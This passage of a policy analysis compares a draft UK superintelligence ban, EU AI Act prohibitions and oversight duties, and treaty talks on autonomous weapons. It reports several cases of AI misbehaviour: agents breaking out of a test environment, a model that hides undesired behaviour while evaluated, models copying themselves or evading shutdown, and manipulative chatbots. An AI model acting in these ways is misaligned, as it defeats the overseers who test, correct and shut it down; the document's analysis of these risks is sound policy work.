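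Section 3 also leaves open how much of the state a system must be able to defeat, and for how long. In November 2026 a cyberattack led the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays benefits, to take some services offline. Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the prime minister, Andy Burnham, called the attack "enabled using AI tools". The attack stopped part of the government from doing some of its work, so a fairly modest hacking tool might come closer to meeting the definition than the word "superintelligence" suggests. A prosecutor would still have to show that the damage to national security was serious and came more from the AI's abilities than from the attackers'.

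### Resources, skills and accelerants

The draft restricts three kinds of precursor. One is precursor resources, which are measurable inputs essential for building superintelligence. The Home Secretary, whom the draft puts in charge, would have to list compute as one of these resources. The Home Secretary could also require large suppliers of compute, such as cloud companies, to record who their customers are, how much capacity each one gets and, if known, what it is for. All suppliers would have to report suspected crimes under the Act, much as banks report suspected money laundering. The draft does not limit how much compute anyone may use.

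Precursor skills are abilities that suggest a system is getting closer to superintelligence. The draft names four:

- gaining unauthorised access to computer systems
- manipulating people into seriously harmful actions
- acquiring enough money, credit or revenue to buy infrastructure, services or staff
- developing dangerous technology, such as biological or nuclear weapons

A skill counts only if the system can exercise it "independently". Under section 5, a system can be independent even when people take part, if their role is "nominal or perfunctory" or they merely carry out the system's directions.

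A precursor accelerant is a scientific or technical objective that would make superintelligence much more likely or feasible. The draft names automated AI research as one, and it defines "automated" more precisely than the American bill does. Research counts as automated if an AI system determines or materially influences its aims, designs or methods, and no person specified or approved them before each material stage. An assistant that writes code to an engineer's plan would be legal, while a system that chose and ran its own experiments overnight probably would not. Unlike section 5, this rule does not exclude nominal human involvement, so an engineer who approved every proposal without reading it might keep the project within the law.

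### Offences, penalties and inspections

The main offence, in section 7, covers anyone who intentionally does work designed to develop superintelligence or "facilitate" its development, or who works with reckless disregard for the risk of doing so. It is also an offence to intentionally deploy or operate a superintelligent system or work on an accelerant.

All of these offences carry a maximum sentence of life imprisonment, compared with 20 years in the American bill. A company could be fined up to £18 million or 10 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. A company with a turnover of £50 billion could therefore be fined up to £5 billion, plus up to about £6.8 million for each day the offence continues. The court would also have to order the company to forfeit the models, data, code and hardware concerned, and would normally have them destroyed.

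The draft's test of recklessness is harsher than the usual one in English criminal law. Since the House of Lords decided *R v G* in 2003, courts have generally asked whether defendants were aware of the risk they took. Under section 8, a developer can be reckless by failing to give "due consideration" to a substantial risk, if a reasonable person with the same knowledge, expertise and resources would have considered it. An engineer could therefore commit a crime punishable by up to life in prison without having thought about superintelligence. The rule's advantage is that companies gain less by avoiding awkward questions.

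Junior staff could also be liable, because section 22 treats anyone who takes part in another person's offence as having committed it. They would have a defence only if they had no such intention, could not reasonably have known what they were part of, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it.

The Home Secretary would have to set up a scheme to protect developers who report an accident after taking the required precautions. This is a sensible answer to the testing problem in the American bill. But the offences would take effect three months after the bill became law, while the Home Secretary would have six months to create the scheme.

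The bill would let inspectors carry out "challenge inspections", a term from arms control. With the Home Secretary's authority but without a judge's warrant, they could enter business premises, copy records and operate the AI system themselves to test it. They could also forbid the company to watch or record the test, which would make it harder for the company to train its next model to pass.

The Home Secretary could stop work in two ways. A suspension notice requires a reasonable belief that someone has broken the rules or is likely to, and that continuing would create a material risk of contributing to superintelligence. An emergency direction requires only that a precursor skill is approaching a dangerous level, whether or not anyone has broken the rules. The direction lasts at most six months, and the Home Secretary must give Parliament reasons for renewing it. The suspension notice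 has no maximum length and need not be reported to Parliament, so a minister who wanted to avoid scrutiny might prefer it. Disobeying either could mean two years in prison.

### A coding model that learns to break in

Suppose Aire, a fictional company in Leeds, trains a new model to write and repair software. On a test with 200 known flaws, the company's old model found 30 and the new one finds 120. The old model could turn 2 of the flaws into working break-ins without help, and the new one can turn 45.

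Under section 5, breaking into systems independently is a precursor skill, but finding flaws is not. The rise from 30 to 120 therefore doesn't count by itself, while the rise from 2 to 45 probably does. The model would have the skill if it planned every step and an employee just typed its commands, but it would be only a tool if a specialist still had to choose the target and write the attack.

Aire's duties under section 13 begin before anyone knows these results. The Home Secretary's regulations would have to make developers screen their training data, avoid rewarding break-ins during training, and manage related abilities that might carry over into a precursor skill. Finding flaws is an obvious example. Aire would commit an offence and face a fine if it skipped the screening without a reasonable excuse, even if the model turned out to be bad at hacking. If it took every precaution and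 the model still got better at hacking, it would not have broken section 13.

Aire could commit the more serious crime, under section 7, without wanting superintelligence, because the draft treats work designed to produce "a material improvement" in a precursor skill as work designed to facilitate superintelligence. If Aire trained its model to break into servers because banks would pay for automated security tests, its managers could face life imprisonment, and the benefit to the banks would be no defence.

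If Aire wanted only better code, the prosecutor would have to prove recklessness, which has two elements. The first is a substantial risk of facilitating superintelligence, which section 8 presumes once a precursor skill has materially improved. The second is that Aire ignored the risk or went ahead when a reasonable developer would have stopped. If Aire skipped the screening and the omission was connected to the risk, that breach would prove the second element unless Aire produced evidence to the contrary. An omission that would otherwise have led to a fine could therefore help prove a crime with a maximum sentence of life in prison.

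Taking the precautions would help Aire but would not fully protect it. Under Section 8, the court must consider whether the defendant failed to act on warnings and test results. If a test halfway through training showed 20 break-ins, Aire would therefore be much safer if it stopped and reported the result than if its engineers carried on.

| What Aire did | Change in hacking skill | Likely result |
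|---|---|---|
| Took the precautions, then stopped and reported the jump | Improved | Probably no offence |
| Skipped the screening | None | A fine |
| Took the precautions, saw the jump and carried on | Improved | The court decides whether Aire was reckless |
| Skipped the screening | Improved | Reckless unless Aire can rebut it, with up to life in prison for those responsible |
| Trained the model to break in | Any | Intentional offence, with up to life in prison for those responsible |

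Much therefore depends on what counts as a material improvement. The test in section 13 is whether an expert would see "a meaningful increase in the AI system's capacity", but the section sets no minimum level and no baseline. Every model starts training with no skills, so compared with that point, everything it learns is an increase. Comparing the new model with Aire's previous one would make more sense. Comparing it with the best model on the market would let every company catch up with the leader. Regulations could settle the matter, but Parliament would be creating a crime with a life sentence before anyone had chosen the baseline.

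### Where the definition is too wide and too narrow

Section 3 depends on what a system can do, so a prosecutor would not have to wait for it to attack the state. But it would be hard to prove such an ability beyond reasonable doubt in advance. Inspectors have no way to test whether a model would defeat the army. They could test whether it breaks into a replica of a government network, but success would be limited evidence that it could do the same to a real one, because real officials would notice the attack and respond.

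Under section 7, this is less of an obstacle than it seems, because a prosecutor needs to prove only intention or recklessness, not that a superintelligent system exists. It is a much bigger obstacle for the offence of deployment, where the prosecutor would have to show that the system was superintelligent, and probably that the accused knew it. A company that sincerely believed its system was harmless would have a good defence.

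A bigger problem is that section 3 does not require autonomy. Under the draft, an AI system needs only to adapt its behaviour in ways its developers did not fully specify. Suppose the Ministry of Defence ordered software that coordinates thousands of drones under a general's command and could overwhelm any air force, including Britain's own. In the wrong hands, this software could neutralise the armed forces and seriously damage British security. The definition, read literally, covers it even if it never acts without an order. The ban also binds the Crown, so the ministry would have no exemption.

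Sobel seems to have intended something else. According to Pinsent Masons, he told the Commons that superintelligent AI would be "a rogue power stationed inside our data centres, under no one's command". Since *Pepper v Hart* (1993), British courts have been able to consult clear statements by a bill's promoter when a statute is ambiguous. But a judge might find no ambiguity here, because the drafters included "independently" in the list of skills and left it out of section 3.

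There is a case for leaving the word "independently" out of section 3, because a general who used such software to seize power would end democratic control just as a rogue machine would. But a law meant to prevent that would need an exception for ordinary weapons, and the draft has none. If the drafters are concerned only with rogue machines, adding the word would solve most of the problem.

The definition would do little about gradual disempowerment, because section 3 requires a single system that can seriously damage national security, and gradual disempowerment need not involve one. The word "displace" does seem to fit ministries and police forces that hand over their decisions to AI, but the list of authorities omits Parliament, the courts, employers and the press. The definition might apply at the end of the process, if one system had become so embedded that it could cripple the government,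 but by then a ban would be hard to enforce.

### What naming the precursors gains and costs

Naming the precursors makes the law more predictable than the American phrase "could lead to", because a developer can test its model against the four definitions. The Home Secretary could add a skill only with Parliament's approval. Before imposing precautions, the Home Secretary would have to explain to Parliament why they were adequate and no broader than necessary. The Home Secretary would then have to review that assessment at least every six months.

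But people want AI to have many of the named skills. An AI agent that ran an online shop well enough to pay for its own servers might have the financial skill. The definition of dangerous technology mentions vehicles "capable of causing physical harm", so a system that designed delivery vans by itself could arguably qualify. Because the draft restricts improvement in these skills without setting a minimum level, it would apply to weak systems as well as strong ones.

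The bill would probably harm computer security most. Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems* reports that Anthropic gave selected technology companies access to its Claude Mythos model after claims that the model had discovered thousands of security flaws, some unnoticed for years. A British company that deliberately trained a similar model to find and exploit such flaws could be committing a crime, even if it only wanted to help people fix them.

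The government itself wants tools of this kind. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (Narayan, 2026), a written statement by the AI minister, announced plans to strengthen government cyber defences with frontier AI. Under the bill, the government could still buy models trained abroad, because the offences apply only if a substantial part of the work takes place in the United Kingdom. A London laboratory that trained its models on American servers would probably still be covered, since its staff would do much of the technical work in Britain. The bill would require the government to seek a treaty, but at least until other countries adopted the same ban, it would probably depend more on foreign developers. A licence for supervised defensive work would reduce this dependence, but somebody would then have to decide which hacking tools were defensive.

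### The kill switch and the January debates

Sobel and ControlAI had earlier tried a smaller measure, a "kill switch" amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. It would have let a minister, as a last resort, order British data centres to shut down in an AI emergency. According to Computer Weekly, operators would have had to install the necessary equipment and hold regular drills, and could have challenged a shutdown in the High Court. Eleven MPs from several parties supported the amendment.

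ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* defines superintelligence as AI that can "autonomously compromise national security, escape human oversight, and upend international stability". The word "autonomously" would exclude the drones under a general's command. But the "and" means a system must be able to do all three, so one that could quietly take over Britain without disturbing other countries might fall outside the definition. A mistake under the amendment would also matter less than one under the bill, because a closed data centre can reopen, whereas an engineer convicted under the bill might spend years in prison.

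Baroness Foster, a former first minister of Northern Ireland, had used similar words in the House of Lords on 29 January 2026, during a debate on an international moratorium. Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026) records her describing systems "capable of outsmarting experts, compromising our national security and upending international stability". Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 29th January 2026* (2026) records another peer in the same debate citing the Warnock committee's 14-day limit on embryo research as a rule that Britain had set before the science made it necessary. The comparison supports acting early, but section 3 contains nothing as easy to measure as a 14-day limit.

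Three weeks before that debate, Lord Fairfax asked the government to prevent the development of superintelligence in Britain and to champion an international agreement prohibiting it, according to Parallel Parliament's *Thursday 8th January 2026* (2026). Peers had proposed the main aims of Sobel's bill months before he introduced it.

In September the Liberal Democrat peer Lord Clement-Jones proposed another kill switch amendment, which he called a "vital safety net", according to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*. The government rejected the idea. Mondaq's *AI Judgment Day On The Horizon, While UK Lawmakers Play Catch Up* argues that such a switch would work only with international agreement on when and how to use it. This is a fair objection to relying on a switch alone, because closing British data centres would not stop copies of a model running elsewhere.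 But a switch could still help against attacks that people or AI systems launch from British servers.

### The government's refusal and the bill's progress

In December 2025 Kanishka Narayan, then a junior minister, told Parliament that superintelligence was uncertain but that its possibility "must be taken seriously" (Parallel Parliament, *Artificial Intelligence*, 2025). When Sobel introduced his bill, the government refused to back it but was exploring narrower measures against national security risks, according to *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (Figueiredo, 2026).

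In October Narayan announced a specialist team to respond to major incidents involving AI agents. He also promised to consider how the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill could better protect essential services, and he accepted that the government could not rely solely on AI companies to assess their own risks. Testing by AISI, the government's testing institute, is voluntary, and Mondaq reports that Anthropic decided not to submit Claude Mythos 5.1 to it before release. Sobel's bill would give inspectors compulsory access to systems in Britain, though this might not help much with a model trained and kept in California.

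According to Stan, the members of both houses who had urged Burnham to support the bill included 15 former ministers. Parliament scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principle, for 13 November. That debate apparently did not happen, because Davies (2026), in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*, described a debate on 19 November as the first on the subject in the Commons chamber. Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP, planned to use the 19 November debate to call for binding rules on the most powerful systems.

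Sobel introduced the bill under the Ten Minute Rule, which lets a backbencher make a short speech for a new law but does not guarantee time to debate it. A single MP can usually block such a bill by objecting when its turn comes. According to Mondaq, the next parliamentary session is not expected before late 2027, so the bill could remain pending without progress for a year or more.

Burnham moved closer to the campaigners' language on 30 November. In 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he called for countries to agree that "humans must always retain control over AI systems". He wants the G20, which Britain will chair in 2027, to adopt a "Manchester Compact". Under the compact, people could tell when AI was going wrong and step in, developers would disclose risks and incidents, and independent experts would check their work. It would also aim to keep AI away from people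 who would misuse it.

Burnham's proposal differs from Sobel's because a developer could comply with it by showing that people could control a very powerful system. Sobel's bill would ban any system with the forbidden power over the state, and section 7 rules out the defence that the developer had followed voluntary safety rules.

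## The European Union's bans on particular uses of AI

The European Union already bans some uses of AI, whereas the American and British bills are based mainly on what a system could do. Article 5 of the AI Act has forbidden eight practices since 2 February 2025 and two more since 2 December 2026. None of these bans covers loss of human control, which the Act treats as a risk that companies must manage.

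### The ten practices

Most of the bans have conditions or exceptions. The table follows the amended text in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026).

| Forbidden practice | Main limit on the ban |
|---|---|
| Manipulating people with subliminal, manipulative or deceptive techniques | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
| Exploiting people's age, disability, or social or economic situation | Applies only if significant harm results or is reasonably likely |
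| Scoring people on their behaviour or personality | Applies only if the score leads to disproportionate treatment, or to worse treatment in an unrelated setting |
| Predicting that someone will commit a crime | Applies only if the prediction rests solely on profiling or personality |
| Building facial recognition databases from images taken off the internet or CCTV | Applies only to untargeted collection |
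| Inferring emotions at work or in education | Allows medical and safety uses |
| Inferring race, religion, politics or sexual orientation from biometric data | Allows labelling and filtering of lawfully acquired data |
| Identifying people in public places in real time for the police | Allows searches for certain victims and suspects, and prevention of attacks |
| Making realistic intimate or sexual images of a real person without consent (new) | Applies to providers only if the images are the system's purpose, or foreseeable and poorly guarded against |
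| Making child sexual abuse material (new) | Has the same limit for providers |

Nearly all of these bans apply to anyone who first offers such a system in the Union, puts it into service there or uses it, so they cover an American company whose chatbot is available in Spain. The ban on real-time identification applies only to use. *Prohibited AI Practices under the EU AI Act* (2025), a legal study, describes the restrictive scope of Article 5 as limited, and the right-hand column of the table supports this.

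### What counts as manipulation

The ban on manipulation is the most relevant to human control, because it concerns systems that lead people into decisions they would not otherwise have made. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) divide it into four conditions:

- Somebody places the system on the market, puts it into service or uses it.
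- The system uses a subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive technique.
- The technique materially distorts people's behaviour, or aims to.
- The distorted behaviour causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

All four conditions must hold at once, with a plausible causal link from the technique to the behaviour and from the behaviour to the harm. The guidelines are not binding, since only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means. They advise authorities to read the bans narrowly because violations carry the Act's highest fines.

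One of the Commission's examples is a chatbot meant to give advice on exercise and mental health. It exploits some users' weaknesses and gets them to exercise too much, without rest or water. If the provider could reasonably expect some of them to follow the advice and suffer a heart attack, and took no proper precautions, the chatbot is illegal even though nobody intended the harm. But fairly small changes would make the chatbot legal.

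The ban does not apply while the company is still testing the chatbot in its laboratory, because the Act exempts research, testing and development before a system reaches the market. The Commission points out that developers may even experiment with manipulative techniques at this stage. They would lose the exemption if they tested the chatbot on the public in real-world conditions.

If the chatbot were on sale but only explained, accurately and openly, why hard training makes people fitter, that would be lawful persuasion. It would be using a manipulative technique if it detected that a user felt worthless after missing a session and exploited that feeling to keep the user training. The Commission reads the word "purposefully" in the ban to include manipulation that no person planned. The ban can therefore cover a system that learned manipulative techniques from its training data, or because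 those techniques earned it better ratings from the people who trained it.

The third condition is that the technique substantially reduces people's ability to make an informed decision and changes what they do. If the chatbot manipulates a marathon runner who would have trained just as hard anyway, it has not distorted that runner's behaviour. Authorities would normally consider the average member of the group the system targets, a test the Commission borrows from consumer law, but they can consider a particular person if the manipulation is highly personalised. They need only show that the technique is likely to distort behaviour, so they can act before it does.

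Finally, the harm must be significant. A heart attack qualifies, while bruises and temporary discomfort normally do not. The Commission says that, unlike the well-being chatbot, a chatbot that uses subliminal techniques to help people stop smoking is legal, because the stress of quitting is temporary and the health benefits outweigh it. Authorities should also consider how many people a system harms, how vulnerable they are and whether the damage is reversible.

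The harm condition keeps the ban from covering useful products, but it also limits how well the ban can protect human control. The harms that count are mainly physical, psychological, financial and economic. If an assistant covertly taught millions of people to defer to its judgement, but each of them remained healthy, solvent and content, an authority would struggle to identify a significant harm to any of them. Yet together they would have given up much of their influence, which is close to what Kulveit and colleagues mean by gradual disempowerment.

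One example in the guidelines comes closer to losing control of a machine. It involves a system that learns to recognise when people are evaluating it, suspends its undesired behaviour, and resumes it when the evaluation ends. The Commission calls this particularly dangerous because it defeats external human oversight, and says the system may be illegal if significant harm is reasonably likely.

An authority could argue that such a system deceived its testers into approving a release they would otherwise have refused, and that the release then hurt other people. It could argue this because the person harmed need not be the person deceived. But the authority would still have to show that all four conditions were met, so deceiving testers would not be illegal in itself. The American bill, by contrast, would ban a system able to evade shutdown commands even if it had harmed no one.

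### Why no ban covers loss of control

Each of the ten bans covers something that people do to other people with AI, such as scoring them, identifying them or making sexual images of them. Loss of control is a failure that can happen while people are using a system for a legal purpose. It fits poorly in a list of forbidden products and uses because no company offers it as a feature.

The Act's design is a further obstacle. Most of Article 5 rests on the Union's power to regulate its internal market, and the Act works like a product safety law, which applies once a product is brought to market. It exempts research before release and AI used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A laboratory could build a superintelligent system without breaching Article 5 if it had not yet offered the system to anyone in the Union or put it to its intended use there.

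The research exemption would probably have covered the Hugging Face breach, even if it had happened in Europe. The exemption does not cover tests in real-world conditions, but the Act defines these as tests of a system for its intended purpose outside a laboratory or simulated environment. OpenAI designed its test for an isolated environment, although the agents broke out of it. Other laws, such as those against computer intrusion, would still apply.

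### Oversight and systemic risk

The Act handles loss of control through duties on developers rather than bans. Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those that help decide who gets a job or a loan. Providers must design these systems so that overseers can understand the system's limits, watch for their own tendency to trust its output too much, override its decisions, and stop it safely.

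Article 14 comes closest of the Act's provisions to addressing gradual disempowerment, because it covers the ordinary institutional decisions that people might hand over one by one. It requires that somebody be able to overrule the machine, though an official with 200 cases a day may have little time or reason to do so. Article 14 does not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus on AI, a set of amendments adopted in 2026, postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for systems built into products such as medical devices and lifts, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

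For the most capable general-purpose models, the Act relies on the concept of systemic risk. This is a risk of serious, large-scale harm that is specific to models whose capabilities "match or exceed" those of the most advanced models. Because the Act compares models with each other, nobody has to decide what counts as superhuman. But the law also has no upper limit, so the provider of a model that far outperformed every human would have the same basic duties as the provider of one that merely led the market.

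The Act presumes that a model has such capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 operations. A provider can try to rebut the presumption. The Commission can also add models below the threshold, which partly compensates for the threshold covering fewer capable models as training becomes more efficient. Providers of these models must test them, assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and secure the models against theft. The Commission confirmed when it began enforcing these duties that the risks include loss of control, according to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026).

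A voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, explains how to comply. Its safety chapter names four risks that signatories must always assess: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear dangers. The chapter describes loss of control as people losing the ability to reliably direct, modify or shut down a model, which is close to what supporters of a ban want to prevent. Signatories also promise to go ahead with a model only if they judge its systemic risks acceptable.

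That promise resembles a conditional prohibition, but each company proposes its own criteria and is the first to judge whether it has met them. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) lists Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI among the signatories. Meta has not signed. It is still bound by the Act but can choose another way to show that it complies.

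The Commission can overrule a company's judgement. Article 93 lets it ask a provider to reduce a systemic risk if the Commission's own evaluation has raised serious and substantiated concerns. It can also ask the provider to restrict a model's availability, withdraw it from the market or recall it. The Act calls these "requests", but a provider that ignores one can be fined.

This power is the closest thing in European law to a ban on a dangerous model, but it has two large gaps. Withdrawal takes a model off the European market but does not stop its developer from running it in California. And if the developer has already let anyone download the model, the Commission cannot retrieve the copies.

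### Adding to the list

Only new legislation can add a practice to Article 5. The Commission must review the list every year and report to the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states. Those two bodies must agree on any change. By contrast, the Commission can adjust the 10^25 threshold itself, unless Parliament or the Council objects.

The two newest bans did not take effect until December 2026, about ten months after the Commission began investigating X. It opened that investigation in January under a different law, the Digital Services Act, after manipulated sexual images linked to X's Grok tool appeared on the platform. Parliament and the Council adopted the Omnibus, which contains the bans, on 8 July, according to AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* (2026), a guide by the Slovenian regulator.

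That is fast for European legislation. It helped that the harm was easy to recognise, the victims were sympathetic, and a suitable bill was already going through Parliament. Legislators who wanted to ban superintelligence would first have to agree on a definition and, if the campaigners are right, might have no time to respond after the first serious case.

### Enforcement so far

No authority appears to have announced a fine or a formal case under Article 5 by December 2026, 22 months after the first bans took effect. This could mean that companies obey the bans or that few officials are checking. Enforcement also started slowly, because the rules on fines did not apply until August 2025, also the deadline for member states to name their enforcers. Legal 500 reports that delays in setting up national authorities were one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk AI.

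National authorities enforce most of Article 5, and the European Data Protection Supervisor does so for the Union's own institutions. The Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models. It also supervises AI systems whose provider made the underlying model, and AI systems built into the largest online platforms and search engines, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. If ChatGPT manipulated its users, the case would go to the AI Office.

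The maximum fine for a forbidden practice is €35 million or 7 per cent of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. The maximum for breaching the duties on general-purpose models is €15 million or 3 per cent. A company with a turnover of €50 billion could therefore be fined up to €3.5 billion for selling a manipulative chatbot, but only up to €1.5 billion for failing to manage the risk of losing control of its best model. The Act's own penalties are fines, whereas the American and British bills include prison sentences.

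The AI Office first used its investigatory powers over general-purpose models on 29 August 2026, when it sent developers formal requests for information about safety, security and outside evaluation. Mondaq describes such requests as a preliminary step before formal proceedings. The Commission has not named the developers, but Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible, reportedly confirmed that they included makers of some of the world's most advanced models. The office also wrote to more than 30 companies that had not published proper summaries of their training data.

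On the first day of the new bans, the Commission asked Google, Apple and Meta about "nudification" apps on their services. But it did so under the Digital Services Act, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026). The Commission's guidelines on the bans were still a draft, open for comment until 8 January 2027.

Edwin Weijdema of the software company Veeam expects authorities to issue more corrective orders than major fines in the first year, according to Help Net Security's *How to report an AI Act violation in the EU* (2026). He argues that an order to stop using a system until it complies could hurt a business more than a fine.

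The Commission also faces political pressure from both sides. After it announced an €890 million fine for Google under another law, President Trump accused it of "robbing" American companies. Chloé Touzet of SaferAI, one of the groups that urged the Commission to use its new powers, told Soares that the first three to six months were likely to set the tone for years.

### Banning uses or banning capabilities

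The best argument for banning uses is that investigators have something definite to look for, such as whether an employer monitors its workers' emotions. The workers can often tell, and anyone can complain to an authority. A ban on uses also covers new technology without amendment, because a ban on social scoring applies whether the score comes from a simple formula or a frontier model. It also leaves researchers free to build capable systems and find good uses for them.

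The ban on manipulation is hard to apply because "material distortion" and "significant harm" are matters of degree. Authorities can still draw on decades of cases about misleading advertising when they judge a suspect chatbot, but they have no similar cases to help them decide whether a model could disempower humanity.

The main objection to these bans is that a dangerous general-purpose system may never be used for any of the purposes they list. OpenAI's agents, for example, did not manipulate consumers, score citizens or scan faces. A model could help design its own successor, or copy itself to servers its developer did not know about, without breaking any of the ten bans. Adding more uses to the list would not solve this, because the danger comes from what the system does without being asked.

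Complaints would also work less well for loss of control, because the people outside a laboratory who might suffer from it can't know that it is coming. The AI Office's public complaints tool does not accept complaints about the duties on general-purpose models. The Office has separate channels for businesses that build on another company's model and for insiders, who can report anonymously. Reports from insiders probably matter most for loss of control.

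Defenders of the Act can answer that Article 5 is not its only safeguard. The duties on models with systemic risk apply whatever people use the models for, and the Commission can demand that a provider withdraw one. This answer is reasonable for models on sale in Europe but much weaker for unreleased models, and METR's work at Anthropic showed that these include some of the most capable.

The two new bans suggest a way to combine both approaches. According to William Fry's *AI Act Prohibitions And Marking Deadline* (2026), a system that can produce the forbidden images is illegal to sell only in two cases. The first is when producing them is its purpose. The second is when its design, training or capabilities make such images a foreseeable and reproducible result without significant technical changes, and the provider lacks adequate safeguards. The recitals, which explain the law's aims,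 give examples of safeguards such as cleaning the training data, teaching the model to refuse and filtering its output.

Legislators could write a similar ban for loss of control. It would forbid releasing a model that foreseeably and reproducibly evades shutdown or breaks out of its test environment, unless adequate safeguards prevent this. Legislators would not need to define superintelligence, and regulators would judge a model by behaviour that testers can try to provoke. Like Burnham's compact, the ban would permit a very capable model that people could reliably control.

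Compliance would be harder to test than it is for image generators. An inspector can ask an image generator for a forbidden picture a thousand times and count how often it complies. A model that recognises when it is being tested, like the one in the Commission's guidelines, might pass a thousand shutdown tests and still resist a real shutdown. The rule would also apply only from release, so legislators who wanted to prevent another Hugging Face breach would have to narrow the exemption for research and testing as well.

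## Autonomous weapons and the attempt to require human control by treaty

The EU's AI Act exempts military systems, but since 2014 governments have been trying to agree on how much control people must keep over autonomous weapons, which can find, select and attack a target without anyone approving the strike. The talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on mines, incendiary weapons and other arms. In November 2026 its parties agreed to spend two more years developing an instrument, but they did not agree that it would be binding. Supporters of a ban take some hope from the fact that parties to the same convention banned blinding lasers before armies had used them widely.

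### The ban on blinding lasers

In the early 1990s several armies were developing portable lasers that could destroy eyesight from a distance, and by 1995 a Chinese company was advertising one. After a campaign by the Red Cross and Human Rights Watch, the parties to the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons adopted Protocol IV in October 1995. It forbids states to use or transfer laser weapons "specifically designed" to cause permanent blindness, even if blinding is only one of their functions in combat.

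The words "specifically designed" made the ban acceptable to armies. They hardly needed blinding weapons, but they use lasers to measure distances, guide bombs and disable enemy sensors, and any of these lasers can injure an eye. The protocol lets them keep this equipment and expressly excludes from the ban any blinding that happens incidentally during legitimate use.

The same words also made the ban narrow. A laser designed to burn out a tank's sights is legal even if it blinds the gunner. The protocol does not forbid developing or producing blinding lasers, and it does not provide for inspectors. A government accused of breaking it could claim that its laser had another purpose, and the accuser might need the design documents to prove otherwise.

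The protocol defines blindness as an irreversible loss of vision to below 20/200, which an optician can measure, but negotiators have found no similar measure for human control.

### Agreement among 128 states

The convention has 128 parties and works by consensus, so a single state can block a new protocol. After three informal meetings of experts, the parties set up a standing expert group in 2016, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. In 2023 they asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", according to a UN report (2025). This allowed states to work on a text without first deciding whether it would bind them.

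Defenders of the consensus rule argue that it keeps the major military powers involved. South Africa wants negotiations on a treaty but warned in September 2026 against moving them elsewhere, according to a transcript of the UN's *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties*. But the rule also gives a veto to the states with the most to lose. The convention has produced no new law regulating weapons in 30 years, according to the Guardian's reporting in Bot Mutiny's *UN Talks on Autonomous Weapons Treaty Collapse in Geneva After Russian Objections* (2026). (A 2003 protocol deals with clearing up unexploded munitions.)

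### Forbid some systems and regulate the rest

Most supporters of a treaty favour a two-tier approach, which would ban some autonomous weapons and regulate the others. The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), the expert group's working draft as of that December, followed this approach.

The draft would prohibit the use of autonomous weapons that are inherently indiscriminate, that cause unnecessary suffering, or that otherwise cannot be used in line with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war. It would also prohibit using any system whose effects people cannot anticipate and limit as that law requires. States could use other systems under certain conditions. Commanders should limit the types of target, the area, the duration and the number of attacks. The weapon should not be able to change its mission significantly without human intervention, and people should be able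 to switch it off in time, unless it can disable itself.

This ban would add little because a weapon nobody can use lawfully is already illegal to use. A treaty would make the rule clearer but might not remove any weapons. In an August 2026 working paper, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026), which promotes the laws of war, recommended going further and banning autonomous weapons designed or used to target people directly. Other autonomous weapons could target only objects that are military by nature, such as tanks, and not objects such as a bridge that becomes a target only because an army is using it. These rules would be easier to apply than a general duty to obey the law, because a sensor can recognise the shape of a tank but may not be able to tell a soldier who is fighting from one who is trying to surrender.

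The group's definition of an autonomous weapon is broader than the one for blinding lasers. On the last day of the group's talks, in September 2026, its chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, explained that the test is what a system "is capable of" doing, according to a UN transcript. The group had considered but did not adopt definitions based on a weapon's design purpose or primary function. A state therefore could not exempt a drone that selects its own targets by claiming it designed the drone for remote control.

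The definition excludes weapons used against specific targets that people have already chosen, such as a guided missile that an officer fires at a particular tank, or a weapon sent against a particular formation that the officer has identified. It does cover a drone sent to look for any tank in an area, because the drone selects which tank to hit.

### The dispute over "meaningful"

The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013. Hardly any government says it wants weapons without human control, so the phrase won wide support, but states disagree about what makes control meaningful.

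Suppose an officer checks that no civilians are in a five-kilometre square, then launches a drone to attack any armoured vehicle there over the next 30 minutes. On one view, this is enough human control because a person has chosen the type of target, the place and the time. On the other view, it is not enough because nobody will judge the individual attack. For example, an ambulance could stop beside a tank after 25 minutes without the officer ever knowing.

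The United States prefers the term "judgement" to "control". Since 2012 its defence department has required that commanders and operators be able to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The policy doesn't require anyone to approve each strike, and the appropriate level can vary with the weapon and the setting.

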